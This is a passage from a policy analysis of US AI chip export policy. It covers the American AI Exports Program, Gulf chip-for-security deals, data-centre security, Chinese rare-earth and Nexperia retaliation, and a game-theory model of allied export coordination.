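Washington's main commercial answer is the American AI Exports Program, which it launched in October 2025 (Jamison, 2026, *Commerce Department Seeks Proposals for Full-Stack AI Export Packages*). Groups of companies put together packages, which American diplomats offer to foreign governments and other buyers. Each package must cover five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

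The programme's rules, set out in Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, show that the Commerce Department has China in mind. Applicants had to name at least one target market and the foreign competitors there, and they had a stronger case if American involvement could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. Foreign companies may take part unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware by value is American. Nokia or Samsung could therefore supply part of a package, but a mostly European or Korean one would need special justification.

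Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department approved 33 packages and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups behind them, and several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Approval gives a group government support but not a contract. The groups appear to have delivered nothing under the programme by early December, less than three weeks after approval.

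The AI Exports Program offers faster review of export licences, introductions to foreign officials and priority referrals for federal loans. Faster review is worth more now that chip sales to Malaysia need a licence. A referral does not guarantee a loan, however, and Lang argued before the programme took shape that the lenders needed redesigning "from the bottom up". Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, see a risk that the programme will approve deals that companies would have made without it.

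A full package may also be the wrong product for a host government. Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud system and includes its data tools and AI agents (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A ministry could use it to automate paperwork, but it would not replace a Chinese bid to build a data centre. A second route, which opened to applications on 30 November, better suits a government that wants a data centre, because companies can apply for support for a single foreign deal and supply only the layers the buyer wants.

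### Access in return for security in the Gulf

The United States has gone furthest in the Gulf, where it has traded large numbers of chips for security conditions and investment. It reached agreements first with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and its later agreement with Qatar follows the same pattern.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington granted | Up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for the AI company G42 in 2025; licence-free access for the government and approved companies since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for the state-backed company Humain in 2025 | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 |
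| What the host promised | Measures against diversion, customer checks, matching investment in American AI infrastructure | Security and reporting requirements | Controls on physical and remote access, customer checks |
| Washington's hold | G42's approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless it meets a condition or BIS renews it | A licence that BIS can revoke | BIS monitors compliance |

The UAE deal began in May 2025 with plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. G42 is building it, and American companies will help run it. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments also agreed to strengthen checks on who uses it. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* adds that access depends on the UAE's commitment to make matching investments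 in AI infrastructure in the United States.

In July 2026 BIS put the UAE in a group of countries that includes close American allies, but it still requires a licence for AI chips unless every recipient is a government agency or an approved company. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), approved G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies. Corporations owned by the Emirati state do not count as government agencies.

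Saudi Arabia started level with the UAE but has fallen behind. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), political economist June Park attributes the gap partly to the UAE's defence ties and easier-to-verify compliance. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling, but it isn't clear whether Saudi Arabia's Humain has a similar arrangement.

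Qatar's deal shows how much the United States can offer. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal includes 100,000 chips for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for centres that American companies run in the country. The department did not name a chip model, but if all 300,000 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, they would have the computing power of about 720,000 H100s, or four-fifths of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could not make a comparable offer without leaving its own developers severely short of chips.

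### How compliance is checked and what has arrived

In the UAE, BIS relies on its officer, the list of approved companies and the expiry date, which forces a review. G42 also cannot negotiate away BIS's controls on how chips are used, which the July rule left in place. According to Holland & Knight, the November restrictions on remote access belong to the same part of the regulations. So although G42 may import chips without a licence, it would need one to buy them for a centre that gave Chinese companies remote access above the November threshold.

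Neither government appears to have published any inspection results, so outsiders cannot judge how well these checks work. The American companies in these centres are probably a stronger safeguard. Microsoft already answers to BIS at home and would risk far more than its Emirati business by hiding a Chinese tenant.

Chip deliveries are harder to count than export approvals. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, gave a target of 200 megawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 would use only about 70 megawatts, so the campus would need chips from later approvals or the American companies' own chips to reach the target. EnterpriseAM still described the campus as under construction in late October. Microsoft, which has a longer history in the UAE, said in November 2025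 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country and licences to ship another 60,400. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was still arranging finance in November 2026, when it signed deals worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

The war with Iran has also damaged some of the Gulf's existing infrastructure. In March 2026 strikes hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its zones there. Keeping a data centre in the Gulf secure now requires protecting it from missiles as well as preventing smuggling.

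These agreements control American chips but do not push out Chinese infrastructure. G42 gave up its links with Huawei, but Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023. If the partners want to limit Chinese-run data centres, they would have to ask for that separately and probably pay for it.

Few other hosts could strike such a bargain. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, and BIS justified its July rule partly by citing the country's help in the war. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether an Abu Dhabi investor's purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the chip approvals. Indonesia and the Philippines can't offer anything on this scale, but they could agree to the security conditions, which are the part of the Gulf deals that matters most for tracking.

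### Technical help on a secure data centre

Strider and SCSP want the partners to help other countries build secure data centres, but do not say what that help would involve. Published government guidance gives a fair idea of what it might include. British security agencies issued advice for data-centre owners and users in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a security design for supercomputers in 2024, and cyber agencies from all the Five Eyes countries issued joint advice that year on running AI systems safely.

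For a Philippine government agency that wanted a small national AI centre, advisers could turn that guidance into five tasks:

1. Before construction, they would check who owns the site and the operating company, and which foreign laws could force the owners to hand over data.
2. They would help design the building in layers, with locked areas for different tenants. The room where telephone companies connect their cables needs particular care, because someone inside it could tap or cut the traffic.
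3. They would divide the network into separate zones for logging in, managing the machines, calculating and storing data. The management zone matters most, since each server contains a small controller that can restart or reprogram it remotely.
4. They would help the agency encrypt its files and keep the keys itself.
5. They would train staff to review access logs and to check each customer's legal identity, ultimate owner and use of the chips.

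The last task would help private operators too, because an operator with good records can quickly answer the questions that sellers of American chips must now ask. Malaysian companies need this help, and it would also give BIS better evidence and cost far less than subsidising a building.

Physical protection is also affordable. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM put fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million, and advanced security at up to 5% of construction costs. For a 100-megawatt centre at American building prices, 5% would be $40 million to $60 million.

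Backing up data is harder for a small state, because it has no second region to move the data to. Estonia has partly solved this by keeping copies of its core databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. The partners could offer host countries similar space.

Much of this advice would also work in a data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips, where American licences give no leverage. An Indonesian ministry that kept its own encryption keys and closed off the management network would limit what its Chinese supplier could see. Encryption would not fully protect the data, because most systems have to decrypt it before a chip can work on it, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read it then. Washington might dislike helping to make a Huawei centre acceptable. But if the partners' main fear is that Beijing could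 read another government's files, refusing to help would leave those files more exposed.

### Is American dependence any better?

Host governments can object that this would replace dependence on China with dependence on the United States, and they have recent evidence. In June 2026 Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which were unavailable until 1 July. Afterwards the EU stressed the need for digital sovereignty, and Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, told Axios that much of the world would now lean a little more towards Chinese open-weight models. Helberg, the head of Pax Silica, called the push for home-grown infrastructure "backward and counterproductive", which is unlikely to reassure countries that want a reliable supplier.

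G42 shows how far the dependence can go. To keep their approval without a new application, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027, but BIS has not explained what that involves. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a clause. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa by promising that they will keep legal and political control of their data. As an American company, G42 would have to give US investigators with a warrant access to its data wherever it was stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist quoted in the article, thinks this would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch.

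American officials and their supporters can reasonably reply, as Lang does, that China's National Intelligence Law gives Beijing unrestrained access to data held by Chinese companies, whereas an American investigator generally needs a court's approval. Several American cloud companies also compete for the same customers, so a host that falls out with one can hire another. But that competition doesn't protect a host when Washington itself cuts off supply. Beijing has also used export restrictions for leverage, as it did with rare earths, so a host can't avoid the risk by switching to Chinese suppliers.

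The risk of being cut off by a supplier differs between models, chips and cloud services, which gives hosts some flexibility. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded, whether it is Chinese or American. Chips keep working after a supplier stops shipping them, although they need spare parts and software support. A rented cloud service can stop the same day. A cautious government might therefore buy American chips, run an open-weight model on them and keep its most important records on its own machines.

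The American programme makes this easier when it supports individual deals than when it sells all five layers together. Allied companies could also help by supplying networks, storage and cooling, so that no single government could shut down the whole system.

The partners could also make their promises last longer. G42's licence-free access runs for less than nine months from the July rule, while a data centre's servers last about five years. Washington could guarantee that hosts that kept to its security conditions would keep receiving parts and software for chips they had already bought, even if a later administration stopped new sales. Washington would give up little by doing so, and it would address the complaint that American terms change faster than data centres can be built.

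## What does joint action cost the partners?

Guaranteeing spare parts would cost Washington little, but governments that joined it in restricting Chinese data centres would risk much more. China could cut off materials their factories need, and the United States could reverse its policy after they had committed. The restrictions could also help Chinese companies replace the allied suppliers that complied.

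### How China licenses rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong permanent magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines 91% and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to figures from ING and the International Energy Agency cited in Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026).

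In April 2025, during the tariff fight with President Trump, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and the magnets that contain them, to any country. A Chinese exporter applies to the Commerce Ministry and names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. The ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. A carmaker with four weeks of magnets in stock could therefore run out while the application was still pending. The ministry later gave some exporters general licences, which cover a year of shipments to an approved customer.

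In October 2025 China announced rules that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. Beijing planned to review requests case by case when the materials were for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Strict enforcement could have given Beijing a say over exports of ASML's machines and TSMC's chips. China suspended the October rules a month later, but its April licensing requirements remain in force.

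### What the 2025 restrictions did to allied industry

China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. CLEPA, the European car-parts trade association, reported in June that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications filed since April, and that several European production lines had shut down. Exports recovered over the summer after American and Chinese negotiators reached a partial deal, so most stoppages were short.

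Beijing can also ration one country while it supplies others. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, but only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share in the series, according to the investor analysis *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). Some American buyers may have found other sources, but the figures suggest that one coalition member could run short while its neighbours received normal deliveries.

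New suppliers will take years to make much difference. The IEA estimates that the magnet projects announced outside China would meet well below 20% of non-Chinese demand even in 2035. The shortage of alternative suppliers affects Washington too. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon is supposed to stop issuing routine waivers for Chinese rare earths, magnets and tungsten, but officials have privately told large contractors that urgent cases will still get them, as Freedom Bunker reports, citing Bloomberg.

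### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 BIS announced that the same restrictions would apply to companies at least half-owned by a listed company, including Nexperia.

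The Dutch government intervened the next day under a 1952 emergency law that let it block company decisions. It cited "serious governance shortcomings" and said it feared Europe would lose crucial technology, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

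China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers had few approved substitutes for the chips, which cost a few cents each. Japan had no part in the Dutch decision, but Honda, one of its largest companies, stopped production in Mexico, cut it in the United States and Canada, and put the cost at about ¥150 billion, or roughly $1 billion.

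In November 2025, China allowed exports for civilian use after Trump met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the Dutch suspended their order. But the court measures against Wingtech stayed in force, and Nexperia is still split along national lines, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

The lawsuits have since multiplied:

- In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia companies and managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. A Chinese court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August, as ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda* (2026) reports.
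- The managers appointed by the Dutch court proposed leaving Wingtech the Chinese business and selling outside investors a majority of the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation.
- In November Nexperia began a $2 billion claim against Wingtech in Amsterdam, while a court in Dongguan barred Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or patents.
- On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said the order had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

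A government that took over a Chinese-owned data centre on its own soil would keep control of the building, but Beijing could retaliate against any company that depended on a factory in China.

### Where the truce stands

Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan in October 2025. China suspended its October rare-earth rules for a year, and the United States cut some tariffs. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Analysts told AFP that American officials wanted a short extension because they were unhappy with magnet deliveries (Arab News, *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*).

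Washington and Beijing had reached a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and critical minerals kept flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). In Beijing's view, BIS broke that bargain by releasing its remote access rule on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit of Trump, Xi and Putin ended three days later without a new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

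China has kept its side of the truce so far. On 24 November it extended until 27 January its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to American government estimates cited in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But Beijing eased only the measures aimed at the United States. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licence requirement and the ban on sales to American military users remain.

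China and the United States are also preparing new trade measures. China will require licences for some walking robots and their parts from 29 December, and may add some AI and biotech products, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). *US-China-Handel* (2026) reports that American trade officials have proposed extra tariffs of up to 20% on Chinese goods, or 40% if the truce fails. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December.

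The partners are not part of these talks, although China's October rare-earth rules would apply to companies everywhere. If the truce lapsed, a German motor maker could need Beijing's permission to export because of an American rule that Germany had not adopted.

### How Beijing answered the San Francisco Declaration

China responded much more mildly to the declaration than to the BIS rule. On 16 November the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised "exclusive groupings" but announced no countermeasure. When asked whether China would raise the pact with Trump, she said only that the two sides were "in communication" about the meeting, according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). Nine days later the state-run Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argued, without making a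 threat, that excluding China would raise costs and cause the signatories' own companies to lose markets.

The day after Mao spoke, another spokesperson called the remote-access rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

The declaration is not binding, but the rule could cut Chinese developers off from much of the compute they rent. Beijing appears to scale its response to the commercial damage. If so, publishing a list of Chinese data centres would probably bring criticism, and the partners would risk retaliation mainly when they refused sales or took over a company. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single summit week, when Beijing also had a reason not to spoil Xi's meeting with Trump.

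### How partners see American consistency

A partner that accepts this risk needs to know that Washington will stand by the policy. The Dutch have reason to doubt this, because about a month after they intervened at Nexperia, Washington postponed the rule on listed companies' subsidiaries as part of the Busan deal. The White House also announced that China would let Nexperia's exports resume, so the Dutch depended on a deal between two other governments to end their crisis.

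American policy on Nvidia has changed even more often. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules. It allowed the sales again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, then in December agreed to sales of the much faster H200 for 25%. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. An ally could fairly ask why it should police the rental of such chips in Malaysia when Washington was willing to license their sale to customers in China.

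Nvidia has since stopped those sales, and the November rule moved American policy the other way. But a week after BIS released it, Trump helped Jensen Huang, a vocal opponent of strict chip controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had resigned earlier that month in a scandal over his ties to a former executive of a company under investigation for chip smuggling. GZERO Media expects both Trump and the next president to struggle to tighten controls while improving relations with Beijing.

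The allies also face American tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and on 25 November his trade officials proposed replacement duties on 14 economies, or 16 by another count, over alleged excess manufacturing capacity. The EU, Japan and South Korea would probably face rates of 15% or less, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden*. Japan and South Korea had signed the San Francisco Declaration ten days before the proposal. Hearings start on 25 January.

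In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, even those living in the United States, from its two newest models, The National reported. The order made no exception for allies, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Thirteen days after the order, Washington hosted the event at which 35 countries signed its statement on AI opportunity. A State Department representative told the newspaper that protecting critical technologies and keeping American technology dominant "are not mutually exclusive". Helberg said the government had been careful with the most powerful models so that friends and partners did not suffer attacks. That is a serious reason, but a foreign hospital or ministry that had built a service on one of the models would still have lost access to it.

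Partner governments responded by hedging. The European Commission had already been preparing a technological-sovereignty package of laws on cloud computing, AI and chips, so the order strengthened an existing EU policy. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners, and that it was "too early to tell" what such export decisions would mean.

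Australia and Singapore talked to Beijing about AI within days of signing in San Francisco, but this was hardly a break with Washington. In September the United States and China had agreed to set up a way to notify each other about AI threats, and officials expected to hold a first dialogue on AI safety around the Shenzhen meeting. Australia's dialogue with Beijing also covers safety and governance.

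American officials can fairly reply that the November rule also cost American companies sales, and that a partner may dislike the tariffs and still fear Chinese access to advanced chips. But a partner that permanently gives up a market is relying on a policy that Washington could trade away at the next summit.

### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Some of the best evidence comes from toolmakers. Naura, the largest in China, doubled its revenue from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. The state also put 344 billion yuan into the third round of its national chip fund in 2024, about as much as in the first two rounds together. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine, although it had not yet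 made working chips.

Investors also seem to have expected the November rule to bring Chinese chipmakers more orders and leave developers with less compute. The day after its release, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu) fell by more than 6%, according to The Business Times.

Supporters of the controls reply that China would have built the industry anyway. It set up the chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American rules, and its companies have taken large shares of the markets for solar panels, batteries and older types of chips, where foreign suppliers faced few such restrictions. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, which undercuts Huang's argument that selling chips keeps China dependent. GZERO Media adds that China already wants American chips badly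 enough to smuggle them and still spends heavily on its own.

The controls have also held back chip output so far. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so more customers won't quickly increase its output.

A rising Chinese market share would not by itself show that a ban had helped Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese developers bought 90 foreign chips and 10 Chinese ones before a ban, and 10 foreign and 15 Chinese ones after it, the Chinese share would jump from 10% to 60%, but developers would have 25 chips instead of 100. Even the five extra Chinese chips would not be evidence that the ban helped if domestic production would have grown that much without it.

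Comparing products would give better evidence. If controls speed up China's industry, Chinese companies should have advanced faster in the tools that the allies banned than in similar tools that they kept selling, starting soon after each ban. If state policy is the main cause, progress should be similar in both groups. Periods when Washington loosened the rules offer another test. The critics would have a stronger case if Chinese buyers had returned freely to Nvidia and Beijing had cut its support for Huawei, but Beijing did the opposite with the H20.

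Controls on chipmaking tools probably speed up Chinese toolmakers, because Chinese factories would otherwise keep buying from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Controls on finished chips and rented compute probably help Chinese chipmakers less, because Huawei is short of factory capacity and memory, not customers. The partners bear the cost unevenly, since the companies that permanently lose sales are mostly Dutch, Japanese and American.

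### Two suppliers and one order

Suppose a Chinese-run data centre needs cooling equipment that only two countries make. If one country sells alone, it earns a profit of 10. If both sell, they split the order and earn 5 each. Each government values keeping the equipment away from the centre at 7, but it gets that benefit only if neither sells.

| | B refuses to sell | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses to sell** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
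| **A sells** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B refuses to sell, A gets 10 by selling and 7 by refusing. If B sells, A gets 5 by selling and 0 by refusing. A therefore does better by selling whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both sell and get 5 each, although each would get 7 if both refused. This can happen even if neither government is greedy or careless.

The next table shows how different arrangements change A's choice.

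| Arrangement | If B refuses: A refuses / sells | If B sells: A refuses / sells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 10 | 0 / 5 |
| Compensation of 4 for refusing | 11 / 10 | 4 / 5 |
| Compensation of 6 for refusing | 13 / 10 | 6 / 5 |
| Penalty of 6 for selling | 7 / 4 | 0 / −1 |
| China punishes a refusal with a loss of 4 | 3 / 10 | −4 / 5 |
| The same, with a stockpile that absorbs 3 of the loss | 6 / 10 | −1 / 5 |
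| The same, with the stockpile and a penalty of 7 | 6 / 3 | −1 / −2 |

Compensation of 4 persuades A to refuse to sell only if A trusts B to refuse as well. With compensation of 6, A refuses whatever B does, but the partners have to pay the two countries 12 in total. A penalty of 6 has the same effect and costs nothing if it works, because nobody sells. That makes it attractive to Washington, and the MATCH Act would use something similar, but it also causes the kind of resentment the Dutch have expressed.

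Chinese retaliation does more damage to cooperation than the temptation to sell. With a loss of 4 each, the two countries get only 3 when both refuse to sell and 5 when both sell, so they would be right not to cooperate. A stockpile of magnets and gallium restores the reason to act together by raising the result of refusing to 6. A could still earn 10 by selling alone, but the penalty needed to deter it would have to exceed only 6 instead of 9.

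IEA members already coordinate their oil stocks. Net importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and members can release oil together in a crisis. After China held back rare-earth shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan built up stocks and invested in Lynas, an Australian producer. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to around 60%. A new joint stockpile would be harder to fill because Chinese exporters now have to name the final user, and Beijing could refuse a licence for material going into storage.

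How well a penalty deters a seller also depends on the chance of catching it. If A has an even chance of finding out that B sold through a subsidiary in Malaysia, a penalty of 6 becomes an expected penalty of only 3, and B gains as much from selling alone as from refusing. The partners could double the penalty, or they could improve the odds of detection by telling one another about their sales and refused licences for the same data centre.
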